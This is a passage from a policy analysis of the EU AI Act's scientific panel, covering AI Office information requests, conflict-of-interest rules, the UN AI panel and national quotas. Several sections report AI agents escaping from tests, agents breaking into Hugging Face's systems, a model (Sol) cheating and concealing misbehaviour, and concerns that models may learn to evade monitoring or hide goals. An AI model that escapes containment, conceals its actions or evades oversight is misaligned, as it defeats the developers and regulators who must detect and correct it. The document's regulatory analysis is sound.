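The Office then used its new powers without any visible help from the panel. It sent its first requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents providers. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, which looks too late because Euractiv reported the requests on 26 August in *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

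The Commission sent two sets of requests. The set about copyright went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright. Some press coverage, such as Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations*, gave the impression that the summer's incidents had led the Commission to question more than 30 companies about safety.

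The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv that not every provider received them because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some. She did not name the recipients. The Commission asked how the companies protect their models from theft by people and by AI, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler reports that providers of high-impact models got additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

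These questions matter for test methods because an external evaluator who gets two days with a chatbot cannot do the elicitation that a serious test needs. The answers should help the AI Office judge how much to trust the companies' test reports. The panel would be well placed to help interpret the answers, but the Commission has not said whether the panel did so.

### The October meeting and the questions that followed

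Virkkunen called a special meeting of the panel for 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. In her speech she mentioned escapes by AI agents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and independent organisations that evaluate models.

The panel discussed these incidents along with monitorability and recursive self-improvement, according to the European Commission. Recursive self-improvement means AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. Monitorability is how well people can follow what a model is doing and why. For example, many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a developer can search this text for signs of a plan to cheat or hide something.

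METR's report on Sol shows how hard such monitoring is to interpret. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour, but it did so fairly openly, and OpenAI caught it and told METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If a future model seemed to misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, because the model could have learned to evade detection. A fall in reported incidents could therefore reflect either better behaviour or missed incidents. To tell which, a regulator has to know how the company looks for incidents as well as how many it has found. METR doubts that ordinary testing before release can settle the question.

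After the October meeting, the panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic, which seem to have gone out in at least two rounds. In October, the Commission asked both companies for details of the breaches and whether they had affected organisations in the EU, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Virkkunen then told journalists in Lisbon that the Office had sent more specific questions on 6 November, asking how many incidents there had been and which had taken place in Europe. Both accounts fit the Commission's description of the requests the panel contributed to, so the panel's questions could have been in either round or both.

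| Requests in 2026 | Recipients | Subject | Panel's known part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late August, safety | Some developers of the most advanced models | Security, external evaluation, monitoring after release | None |
| Late August, copyright | More than 30 companies | Training data summaries and copyright compliance | None |
| October and November | OpenAI and Anthropic | Models that escaped from tests | Contributed questions |

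Punto Informatico gives the panel more credit, saying that the Office followed the experts' advice in sending requests about security, external evaluation and monitoring. But the August requests covered these subjects and went out more than six weeks before the October meeting. The panel could have suggested these subjects at its first meeting, but the Commission has not said that it did.

The questions about the incidents were worth asking. Virkkunen said that companies had reported incidents to the Commission, but that it lacked an overall view and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO, she added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing. If so, even an honest answer could be incomplete. The Commission has not published the questions, and its summary does not mention how the companies detect an escape, which an expert reader would most want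 to know.

It is also unclear what the Commission will do with the answers. Bloomberg's unnamed sources say it plans to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January, but a Commission spokesperson would say only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. A Commission official told reporters that the Act's rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, Punto Informatico reported. The companies could still challenge this reading in court.

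### Five areas of work and no published advice

On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time, with some members online. The AI Office described its enforcement so far and the priorities for which it needs scientific input, according to the European Commission. The office also invited members to propose their own topics.

The afternoon was spent defining the panel's first pieces of work, which cover evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation and other socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The work on evaluations applies to all the others. For example, the choice of harness matters as much for a hacking test as for a game, and the baseline for a biological test might be what a beginner can do with a search engine.

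The Commission did not mention any finished opinion or recommendation in its account of the meeting. Its page about the panel, last updated on 5 November, includes the members' biographies and declarations of interests, but no finished opinions, recommendations or rules of procedure.

The panel has publicly carried out only a small part of its mandate. It has supported enforcement by contributing questions to requests for information, and it has begun to plan work on methods. There is no public sign that it has advised on the classification of a model, produced a tool or template, helped a national authority or issued an alert. Some of this work may be going on in confidence, and six months is not long for 60 people with other jobs, although it is a quarter of their first term.

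Before the panel existed, the Commission had already hired outside specialists, including METR, to help it spot signs that a model might evade human oversight, The Irish Times (2026) reported in March. In September the Commission said it was building secure environments to test advanced models itself, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). This makes the panel less essential as a source of test results, but it could be more valuable as a check on methods, because the AI Office will now have results from companies, contractors and its own staff, and somebody has to judge whether they are comparable.

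Such advice can go out of date quickly. Sol, which METR evaluated in June, and Astra, whose scores appeared in September, scored almost 55 percentage points apart on the same Standard harness. If the panel recommends particular benchmarks, the best models may already be scoring near the maximum on them by the time the AI Office adopts the advice. Rules on how to score cheating, which harness to use and how to report uncertainty would probably last longer.

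## The view that panel experts should have no ties to AI developers

METR's result for GPT-5.6 Sol depended largely on whether the model's cheating counted as failure or was left out. An expert advising the AI Office could have recommended either option, and competent evaluators could defend both. If the expert owned shares in OpenAI, nobody could tell from the advice whether the shares had influenced it, and the expert might not know either.

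Much of a scientific panel's work consists of choices like this, which is the best reason for keeping people with ties to AI developers off it. The panel's warnings matter only if the AI Office, the companies and eventually the courts believe them. A company facing designation has a lot to lose, and its lawyers will look for ways to discredit the experts, such as a member's contract with a rival. An expert who takes money from Anthropic and votes for an alert about an OpenAI model may look like a competitor's agent even if they are right about the model.

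Declarations of interests are the usual remedy, but they leave the interests in place. An official who learns that a panel member has a research grant of 200,000 euros from a developer still does not know how far to discount her advice. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), researchers at Umeå University in Sweden, argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that disclosure alone is insufficient. They want a standing committee on conflicts of interest, with rules on when a member must step aside. That is milder than a ban, because an expert with a tie could stay on the panel and sit out the relevant work. Supporters of a ban can reply that doubts about a panel do harm even if the ties change few votes, which is a separate, empirical question.

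The Citizens, a British campaign group, raised this kind of objection to the UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, a body inside the government's science and technology department. In Byline Times' *Inside the UK’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce* (2023), the group warned that private interests could unduly influence the taskforce and lead it to sideline public safety. The Citizens' *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023) traced the connections of individual advisers. One was on sabbatical from his company, Entrepreneur First, whose investors included Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman, two co-founders of the AI developer DeepMind. A ban on advisers working for DeepMind would not have covered this tie. Tracing such connections can show that an adviser had a reason to be biased, but not that it changed their advice.

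### What Article 10 forbids

The European Commission's implementing regulation contains a narrow no-ties rule. Under Article 10(2), an expert "shall be neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship with such a provider" during the term of office, "which could affect their independence, impartiality and objectivity".

The grammar leaves it unclear whether the last phrase limits only the ban on contracts or also the ban on employment. The first reading makes more sense. An employee depends on the company for a salary, so any job at a provider could probably affect independence. Contracts need the limit because anyone who pays for a chatbot subscription has a contract with a provider, and people who had never used a chatbot would be of little help on the panel. But the regulation does not specify which contracts between a subscription and a consultancy could affect independence, and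 it sets no amount below which a contract is harmless.

The word "provider" also covers more than the large AI companies. A university that releases its own language model may well be a provider, and so may a hospital that puts its own diagnostic software into service. A strict reading of the ban on employment could then exclude the university's professors. The looser reading could let the Commission admit a linguistics professor because her work has nothing to do with her university's model, but an employee of a large developer could try the same argument.

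Independence may also require more than the ban on jobs and contracts. The AI Act itself requires independence from any provider without limiting this to jobs and contracts. The Commission must also consider impartiality and objectivity when it selects members, so it could have turned down a candidate with a large shareholding. Removing a member after appointment is harder. The regulation lets the AI Office dismiss an expert who breaches the duties in Article 10, which include declaring interests. A member who hides her shares has clearly breached that duty. If she declares them, the Office would have to argue that the shares alone make her dependent on the company.

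The rule applies only to the panel. On 3 June 2026, two days after appointing the 60 experts, the Commission appointed Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chair of Siemens, to advise its president and its technology chief on the use of AI in industry. *Von der Leyen's AI pick triggers conflict-of-interest criticism* (Haeck, 2026) reported that this came weeks after Siemens had helped to secure a rollback of the EU's AI rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, complained that the company would now decide how Europe integrates AI. She overstated Snabe's role, since an adviser does not decide. His job is also to promote the use of AI rather than to judge whether a model is dangerous, but Article 10 would probably have barred him from the panel.

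### Ties that the rule leaves open

Suppose five members of the panel each have one tie to the developer of Tern, the invented model. The panel's term runs from June 2026 through May 2028.

| Tie to Tern's developer | Does Article 10(2) bar it? | Must the member declare it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A job there that ended in May 2026 | No, it ended before the term | Very likely |
| Shares worth 400,000 euros | Probably not, since a shareholder is not an employee and need not have a contract with the company | Yes |
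| A grant for the member's university laboratory | Not if the university signed the contract | Very likely |
| An employer that earns 40% of its revenue from testing the developer's models | No, the contract is the employer's | Yes |
| An informal understanding about a job from June 2028 | Not until the member signs a contract | Yes |

The last column is based on Article 10(3). Members must declare any interest that may compromise their independence or that people may reasonably see as compromising it, including relevant circumstances of close family members. They must update the declaration whenever circumstances change. This duty covers many more ties than the regulation's ban does, so the regulation deals with most ties through disclosure. Supporters of a full ban consider this too weak.

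The shares are the clearest gap. If news of an alert took 5% off the developer's value, a member who voted for it would lose 20,000 euros, with no fee to offset the loss. A rule against holding shares in providers would be easy to write and would exclude hardly any experts, because people can sell publicly traded shares. An employee who received shares in a private company might not find a buyer, though.

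The former employee is a harder case. She may know better than anyone else on the panel how the developer tests its models and where it cuts corners. She may also have friends there or hold a grudge against the company. A two-year waiting period would reduce her attachment to the company, but her knowledge would then be two years old, which is a long time in this field.

The member at the testing company has a conflict of interest even if the developer pays her nothing directly. If she backs an alert and the developer switches to another testing company, her employer would lose 40% of its revenue and she might lose her job. Her employer also needs a reputation for honest results, which gives her a reason to judge the alert honestly. An evaluator that refuses payment still depends on the developer for access to unreleased models, which the developer could withdraw if it dislikes the results.

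The regulation does not require members to wait after their term before taking a job with an AI developer. They must keep confidential information secret, but they could join a company a month after assessing its model. A member who hopes for such a job has an incentive to be agreeable throughout the two-year term, and is unlikely to disclose that hope in a declaration.

### Stepping aside, and what the public can check

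The regulation can still limit what a member with a tie does. The panel's secretariat must identify and manage potential conflicts, so Tern's alert could go to a rapporteur with no connection to the company. But the regulation doesn't expressly require a member with a conflict to stay out of a vote. The panel's rules of procedure could add this requirement.

When panel members with ties to a developer step aside, an alert about its model becomes harder to pass. If eight of the 60 members have ties to Tern's developer and sit out the vote, the alert still needs 31 votes, now from the remaining 52, or about 60% of them. The company would therefore benefit from its ties even if every member behaved impeccably. The rules of procedure could hardly fix this by lowering the requirement, because the regulation bases it on the number of members. A strict rule keeping people with such ties off the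 panel would avoid the problem.

A journalist or a company can compare the declarations on the European Commission's page with the members' biographies. They will find it harder to check how the secretariat acted on a declaration, because the regulation does not require anyone to publish who worked on which task or who stepped aside. A reader could learn that a member once worked for a developer but have no way of knowing whether she helped write an opinion on its model. The Commission could solve most of this by naming the rapporteur and contributors on each opinion, and anyone it excused.

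### Forty experts at the United Nations

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI selected its members differently. An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the UN's *FAQ*. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three years. No more than two members have the same nationality.

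Some members of the UN panel work for AI developers. SITA's *Maria Ressaová a Yoshua Bengio boli nominovaní do panelu OSN* reported that Guterres's list included Joelle Barral, who leads research and engineering at Google DeepMind, and Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a principal researcher at a Microsoft laboratory. Article 10 would almost certainly bar both from the European panel. Yet in remarks published by the UN, Guterres described all the members as "independent of any government, company, or institution". He presumably meant that members serve in a personal capacity and take no instructions, whereas supporters of a no-ties rule mean that no developer pays them. Much of the argument about the UN panel comes from this difference in meaning.

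The seats are unpaid, according to the UN's *Open Call for Candidates*. Members therefore do not depend on the UN for money, but they need income from elsewhere, which for a few is a salary from a developer.

During the appointments, governments worried about the experts' independence from other governments. Inquirer reported that the United States objected to the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* reports that Ukraine abstained because of the expert nominated by Russia, who it said had close links with Russian institutions and managed a leading state-owned bank. The United Kingdom supported the panel but said trust in its independence was essential to its legitimacy, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*.

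The panel published its preliminary report in time for a UN meeting in Geneva in July. Tucker and colleagues responded on 8 July that the report had failed to show how the panel secures its independence. The report listed the panel's funders as the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund built on technology wealth. It omitted the amounts, the conditions and the split between money and in-kind support, and it contained no declarations of members' interests. The critics wrote that this was "not evidence of capture", and they did not doubt the integrity of the panel's prominent members.

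Critics of the UN panel compared it with older bodies. The European Medicines Agency publishes individual experts' declarations in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses its experts' interests before meetings and reports. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change keeps individual declarations confidential, but a standing committee reviews them. The critics wanted the UN panel to follow the most open of these models, which is close to what the EU regulation already requires for its own panel.

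Two of the critics' complaints would remain even under a perfect rule on personal ties. The report relied heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, despite warning that developers carry out many safety assessments of their own systems. An expert with no industry connections can still depend on a company's figures, as METR partly did when it used OpenAI's benchmark scores to judge Sol. The critics also asked why the report gave so much space to the most advanced models and catastrophic risks and so little to the harms of existing systems. The report did not explain how the panel had chosen these priorities, which matched the research interests of prominent members, and a ban on company money would not remove that kind of influence.

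Tucker and colleagues disclosed connections of their own. EU grants and the Wallenberg Foundation support their laboratory, and Virginia Dignum sat on the UN body that had recommended creating the panel. These connections do not weaken their argument, which anyone can check against the preliminary report, but they show how hard it would be to find a knowledgeable person with no relevant ties.

### The Byline Times investigation and the case for the panel

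On 21 September 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released a brief on the attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Four days later, Ahmed (2026) published an investigation of the panel, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, which alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies the panel had assessed.

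As the title indicates, Ahmed presented the UN as having acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such an acknowledgement can mean that an organisation found potential conflicts and dealt with them, or that it let them affect its work. The UN's published safeguards are consistent with the first meaning. The UN says members must disclose all financial, professional or personal interests that could create a conflict. In November, Kahl (2026) added in *One Expert, Many Seats* that the UN assessed the declarations before it nominated anyone and agreed on mitigation where necessary, including keeping a member out of certain work. Kahl, who is otherwise critical of how institutions oversee experts with several roles, cited the UN panel as a good example.

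Publishing the declarations would have made it much easier for the panel to answer Ahmed. The dispute was about trust, and because the preliminary report did not list the interests, readers have to trust the UN's assessment of them.

Also in the panel's favour, the UN secretariat does not direct its scientific work, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves its findings. The panel has no regulatory powers, so a biased report could mislead governments but could not by itself free a company from a legal duty. A body that summarises research may reasonably have looser rules than one that can trigger an investigation of a named model.

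The panel also does not seem to have protected the industry in its findings. In its September brief, it said that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked. Its graver concern was that current training methods can lead AI agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. That criticism applies well beyond OpenAI, and the panel published it with a Google DeepMind executive among its members. This is decent evidence that the developers did not control the panel, though it cannot rule out subtler effects on what the panel chose to study.

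Barral's remarks show how a tie to a developer can make an expert's statements harder to interpret. At an event on the day of the brief's release, she said that "investing in fear is not that helpful", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. A listener could take this as a scientist's plea for evidence or as an AI company's preferred message. The two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, also called for a calmer debate at the event, and neither works for a large developer. Barral may well have been right, but her statement was easier to believe because they had said something similar.

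### Money from philanthropists

Ahmed's allegation concerned donors, whose money can tie a researcher to an AI developer indirectly. A charitable foundation may own shares in a developer and also pay for research into the dangers of AI. A researcher on such a grant has no contract with the developer and owns none of its shares. Article 10(2) does not mention this kind of tie, and the researcher may not know what the foundation owns.

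The best-known example involves Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. According to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, Forbes reported that he and his wife, Cari Tuna, had moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit vehicle in early 2025. Forbes later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company, which would be worth up to $7.7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation of $965 billion. Moskovitz said the foundation holds all the shares and he does not personally benefit from them.

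Kevin Bass, a Substack writer, alleged that this wealth helps fund METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models, through the Good Ventures Foundation and the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. Protos did not verify his report. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, though they give it extensive free use of their models for testing. The chief executive of Coefficient Giving wrote that the shares had not gone to his organisation. The allegation is also relevant to the EU because the Commission has hired METR.

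If a harsh evaluation took 1% off Anthropic's value, a foundation with a $7.7 billion stake would lose $77 million, a real loss even for a large foundation. The evaluator's salary would stay the same. The loss would influence her only if she worried about the next grant and believed that the foundation would punish an honest result to protect its shares. That is possible, but it is a much weaker incentive than owning the shares herself.

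A donor's choice of whom to support is probably more important. A foundation that worries about catastrophic risks from AI will tend to fund researchers who already share that worry, so none of them has to change their opinion. If a regulator then recruits heavily from these researchers, its panel may have one outlook even if nobody made an improper payment. This would fit the pattern that Tucker and colleagues noticed in the UN report's priorities, although they did not attribute it to donors.

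Bass claims that warnings about AI doom help raise the value of Anthropic's shares. If so, a harsh report could serve the donor as well as a mild one, and no finding by an evaluator could count as evidence of its independence. Critics would do better to look at decisions a donor could have influenced, such as which companies an evaluator tests and which results it leaves out.

Public research programmes also sometimes combine government money with money from industry and philanthropy. The Alignment Project, run by the UK's AI Security Institute, had 27 million pounds from all three by February 2026, according to Kahl. One of its 60 projects is at LawZero, the non-profit founded by Bengio, who leads the project and sits on both the EU and the UN panels. The grant is worth up to 697,756 pounds over 21 months and goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. He also sits on the programme's advisory board,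 which the British government says has no role in choosing grants. Kahl raised these overlaps as questions for the institutions and made no allegation against Bengio.

A rule against all such indirect ties would probably exclude many of the people who study AI risk outside the companies. A better declaration form would sacrifice much less expertise. Members could use it to name any funder that provided more than a tenth of their employer's income in the past year, and to state whether that funder is an AI developer or is known to own shares in one.

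## The view that frontier expertise should come first, and the case for a broader panel

A strict rule on ties would keep out many of the people who know most about testing advanced AI. Kai Zenner, the European Parliament adviser, argued in Tech Policy Press on 31 October 2025, while the Commission was still choosing members, that the panel needs these people enough to accept some of their ties. Others respond that advice affecting 27 countries needs the trust of all of them, and that people who test models for a living can miss harms to rights, work and public debate.

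### Zenner's case for people who test models

Zenner wants members with hands-on knowledge of what the leading AI companies are building. He thinks the panel especially needs independent evaluators, people outside those companies who have themselves uncovered what a model can do. For example, a statistician with no experience of model evaluations would probably ask about the wide confidence interval in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, but might not think to ask whether the model had copied its answers from hidden source code.

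He wrote that Europe has had "countless expert groups" made up only of AI generalists, with mixed results because the members were often too far from the technology. He named none of these groups, so his explanation is hard to check. An expert group can also fail because nobody in the Commission needs its advice.

Zenner also asked for members in their 20s and 30s who would "actually do the work". He credited much of the success of the code of practice for general-purpose models to its vice-chairs, who put in long hours. Such members would suit a panel that works in groups of three and often without pay. But a young researcher is more likely than a senior professor to hope for a job at an AI company.

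Zenner thinks the best people often have ties to industry, such as contracts for red teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). He accepts this if a "decent number" of members have no such ties and the panel is impartial as a group, but he doesn't say how many would be enough.

An alert needs 31 of the panel's 60 votes, so members without ties to developers can pass one on their own if there are at least 31 of them. If 20 members had ties, for example, the other 40 could still pass an alert.

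A rapporteur and two contributors do most of the work on a task. If the Commission drew three names at random from this panel, there would be a 71% chance that at least one of them had a tie, and about a one in four chance that two or all three did. In practice, the Commission has to consider conflicts of interest, but it also looks for expertise, which will push up the share of tied members if Zenner is right that the best people often have ties. A balanced panel therefore protects the panel's votes much better than its drafts. Allowing at most one tied member per task, and nobody with a tie to the developer concerned, would do more for impartiality than any quota for the whole panel.

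Outsiders could check how many members have ties. The declaration form attached to the European Commission's call for candidates covers jobs, consultancies and research support over the past five years, including support for the organisation where the candidate does research.

The Commission had already moved some way towards Zenner's position before he wrote. Its draft regulation of October 2024 said that experts "shall not have financial or other interests" in a provider, as the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) records in its *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel* (2024). The final text bans only employment and some contracts. ICCL had asked for the opposite change, so that any declared conflict would make a candidate ineligible.

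### Allies with reservations

Like Zenner, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, wanted technical depth on the panel. Its *EU Scientific Panel Feedback* (2024) proposed writing specific technical fields into the regulation, such as training methods, model evaluation and cybersecurity, so that the panel could evaluate the most capable models. But the proposal also included ethics and the social sciences, and it supported a seat for every country.

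A committee of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, also made points on both sides. In its *Comments in Response to European Commission Call for Evidence Survey* (2024), it warned that a limit of three experts per country could exclude scarce skills found only in certain regions. It also thought the panel might need people from law, ethics and the behavioural sciences.

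So even groups with a strong technical interest did not want a panel made up only of testers. They differ from Zenner mainly over who should get priority when seats are limited.

### National quotas

The European Commission's regulation provides for one to three nationals of each EU country on the panel, and the same for Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, which share the EU's single market through the European Economic Area (EEA). A country can go without a seat if it has no suitable applicant or if filling the seat would leave gaps in the panel's expertise. One seat per country takes up 30 of the panel's 60 seats, and nationals of these 30 countries must hold at least 48 in total. Zenner counted Switzerland among these countries, but it is outside the EEA, so the regulation treats a Swiss expert like an American one.

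Zenner objected that advanced AI is a young field and that the smallest countries may not have anyone ready for the job. He urged the Commission to use the exceptions and look for the best candidates, including from abroad.

He blamed the quotas on pressure from national governments, which did have leverage. The AI Act requires the Commission to adopt the panel's rules through the examination procedure, as the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 68 Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* shows. Under that procedure, a negative opinion from a committee of member states blocks the Commission, according to the Council of the EU. But the October 2024 draft already provided for geographical representation, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on European Commission draft implementing regulation*, and the ACM Europe Technology Policy Committee was objecting to the limit of three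 that November, so the quotas were not a last-minute concession. The Act itself also requires fair geographical representation. Governments may still have pressed for quotas in private before the draft came out.

The regulation gives "fair geographical representation" as the reason without elaborating. The Future of Life Institute added that a minimum for every country helps to prevent a few from dominating. There is also a practical reason, since the panel helps national authorities with their investigations and a Latvian inspector may find an expert who reads Latvian more useful. If an alert led the Commission to pull a popular product from the market, a government with no national on the panel could more easily dismiss the science as the opinion of outsiders.

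The weakness of this argument is that members sit in a personal capacity and do not represent their countries. Yet when ELLIS (2026), a network of European AI researchers, congratulated ten affiliated members, it put a flag next to each name and described them as "representing" Italy, Sweden and so on. If governments see members this way too, the quotas may well build trust, but may also lead a government to expect favours from "its" expert.

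The European Commission's list of members gives these totals by nationality:

| Members per country | Countries | Seats |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three | Belgium, France, Germany, Italy, Poland, Spain, Sweden | 21 |
| Two | Austria, Czechia, Finland, Lithuania, Netherlands, Romania | 12 |
| One | Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Denmark, Estonia, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, Malta, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Slovenia | 16 |
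| Outside the EEA | Canada, United Kingdom and United States (two each); Australia, China, Egypt, Switzerland and Ukraine (one each) | 11 |

All 27 EU countries have a member, and 49 of the 60 members are EEA nationals. Liechtenstein is the only country in the quota without a member. It has about 40,000 inhabitants, so it may not have had a suitable applicant.

The minimum of one member per country can have decided at most 16 seats, because only 16 countries have a single member and the Commission chose more than it had to from the countries with two or three. One of those 16 members is the panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, so it would be wrong to assume that these seats went to weak candidates. Zenner had doubts about Malta and Cyprus in particular. Both now have a member, but we can't tell whether he was right from the members' names and nationalities alone.

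The maximum of three experts per country may have excluded more expertise. Seven countries have reached it, and a fourth German or French candidate could have been better than someone who was appointed. The Commission keeps a reserve list of qualified applicants who were not appointed. Comparing that list with the panel would show how much expertise was lost to the quotas, but the regulation does not require the Commission to publish the list.

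The quotas left room for 12 members from outside the EEA, and the Commission appointed 11, which suggests that it wanted about as much foreign expertise as the rules allowed. The EEA nationals can pass an alert without any foreign votes, as the Future of Life Institute had wanted. The 11 other members cannot pass or block an alert by themselves.

The gender rule is less strict. The Commission must aim for balance as far as possible and, when two candidates are equally qualified, prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. Judging by first names, which is a rough method, about 25 of the 60 members are women.

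### Nationality and workplace

An expert's nationality is weak evidence of where they work. Announcements by ELLIS, the University of Cambridge and the University of Essex, and Key4biz's *Nascono lo Scientific Panel e il Forum consultivo*, name the employers of 14 members. The table sorts these members by the country of those employers.

| Nationality and workplace | Members |
| --- | --- |
| EU national working in his own country | Cygert (Poland), de Rijke (Netherlands), Del Ser (Spain), Fritz (Germany), Heintz (Sweden), Quattrociocchi (Italy) |
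| EU national working in the United Kingdom | Abate and Pacchiardi (Italy), Hernández-Orallo (Spain), Mouratidis (Greece), Ó hÉigeartaigh (Ireland) |
| National of a country outside the EEA, working at least partly in Germany | Abdelnabi (Egypt), Andriushchenko (Ukraine), Jin (China) |

The quota counts the five people in Britain as Europeans and the three in Germany as outsiders. A rule based on workplace would do the reverse.

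This partly addresses Zenner's worry about small countries, because a country can find its expert among nationals who have left. Greece's member, Haralambos Mouratidis, directs a data science institute in England, according to the University of Essex's *Essex professor chosen for AI Act Scientific Panel* (2026). But choosing experts who live abroad weakens the argument from trust and local knowledge, because someone who has spent a career abroad may know no one at the authority back home.

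All 14 work at universities or research institutes. Two British universities and a network of AI researchers announced most of them, so they are not a fair sample of the 60, and the share working abroad could be quite different for the whole panel.

### Harms that a model tester may miss

Supporters of a broader panel had some success with the wording of the regulation. The Act requires "scientific or technical expertise" in AI. The Commission's draft added expertise in applied sectors, fundamental rights and equality. The Actuarial Association of Europe (2024) supported this addition but pointed out that the Act did not mention these areas. ICCL welcomed the wider reading too. The final text also covers "sociotechnical" expertise and knowledge of the impacts of AI.

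The European Commission's call for candidates narrowed the range of expertise further. The Commission sought expertise on general-purpose models, and only two of the call's eight areas include rights and social questions. The area on evaluation covers assessments of fundamental rights and economic effects alongside benchmarks and red teaming, and the area on misuse covers discrimination and risks to society alongside biological and nuclear risks. A labour economist could apply, since candidates needed expertise in only one area, but the Commission plainly had other specialists in mind.

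An argument by Walter Quattrociocchi, a panel member at Sapienza University in Rome, illustrates what a broader panel could add. He is a computer scientist, but he studies disinformation and polarisation. He told Key4biz that generative models optimise for statistical plausibility, so they are very good at producing convincing text, whether or not it is correct. Anyone who delegates a task to such a model has to check the result, and more delicate tasks need more checking. He therefore thinks the effort of verification is crucial. He calls what happens when people skip it "epistemia", which La Tecnica della Scuola explains as a feeling of knowing without the critical work of judgement.

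A hypothetical benefits office uses Tern to draft 1,000 decisions a month. An official needs 30 minutes to write a decision from scratch. Reading Tern's draft takes 10 minutes, but checking it against the case file takes 35. If the officials check properly, the office loses five minutes per decision by using Tern, so it saves time only if they check less. If 3% of the drafts apply the law incorrectly and nobody notices, 30 people a month receive a wrong decision. A model tester would report an accuracy of 97%, which sounds excellent. To see the harm, someone has to know how busy the officials are and how many claimants would appeal.

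Zenner could reply that this is a problem for a different body. Even thousands of careless offices might not amount to a systemic risk in the Act's sense, because models much weaker than the leading ones can write a plausible letter. The Commission also has the Advisory Forum for broader input and describes the panel as complementary to it.

The reply is fair for only some of these harms. A leading model that was unusually good at persuading voters could pose a systemic risk, and a political scientist may be better than a programmer at judging how much damage it would do. The Forum cannot issue a qualified alert, so if the panel lacks this knowledge, there may be no warning. The Act also gives the panel tasks in market surveillance, and the Actuarial Association of Europe complained that the draft concentrated on general-purpose models despite this. National authorities that ask for help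 with a recruitment tool or a benefits system will often need someone who understands discrimination law.

### Who got the seats

The European Commission appointed both frontier AI specialists and experts from other fields. Marius Hobbhahn and Adam Gleave each co-founded an organisation that tests advanced models, Apollo Research and FAR.AI, and Miles Brundage and Jacob Hilton used to work at OpenAI. These are roughly the kind of people Zenner had in mind. The panel also includes two legal scholars, Céline Castets-Renard and Michèle Finck, and Judith Simon, a philosopher who works on the ethics of information technology. When it announced the appointments, the Commission said the members had experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and societal impact.

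It is harder to tell whether the panel has the right mix of expertise. The European Commission lists the same eight areas of expertise for the members as it did in the call, so on paper the panel has no gaps, but it does not say how many members cover each area. If only one member could check a developer's account of its training compute, and that member had a conflict of interest in Tern's case, the panel would have nobody to do the check. A table showing the number of members per area would reveal such weaknesses without disclosing members' private affairs.

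Even a full count of members by field and employer would not measure their competence. A computer science professor may never have tested a large model, and a lawyer may have spent two years working with people who test them. It would be more useful to know when each member last helped evaluate a leading model and what they did.

The drawbacks of a broad panel are smaller than Zenner suggests, because the Commission can choose which members work on each task. It can give the design of a hacking test to three people who have run such tests before, without involving a legal scholar. For a study of manipulation, it can pair a tester with a social scientist.

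## The view that a regulator needs its own technical staff and access

Panel members have other jobs, which limits their time however well the Commission matches them to tasks. If each of the 60 members gave the panel one day a month, they would work 720 days a year in total, about as much as three or four full-time officials. People who think a regulator mainly needs its own technical staff doubt that this is enough to keep up with the leading developers.

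Supporters of this view argue that a salaried team can do the continuing work that testing requires and remember what it learned from earlier models. A warning is most useful before release, so testers have to be available when a developer finishes a model, which professors with other commitments rarely are. Testing also has to continue after release, because developers change their models and users find new things to do with them. Between tests, someone has to maintain the test software and replace tasks that have become too easy.

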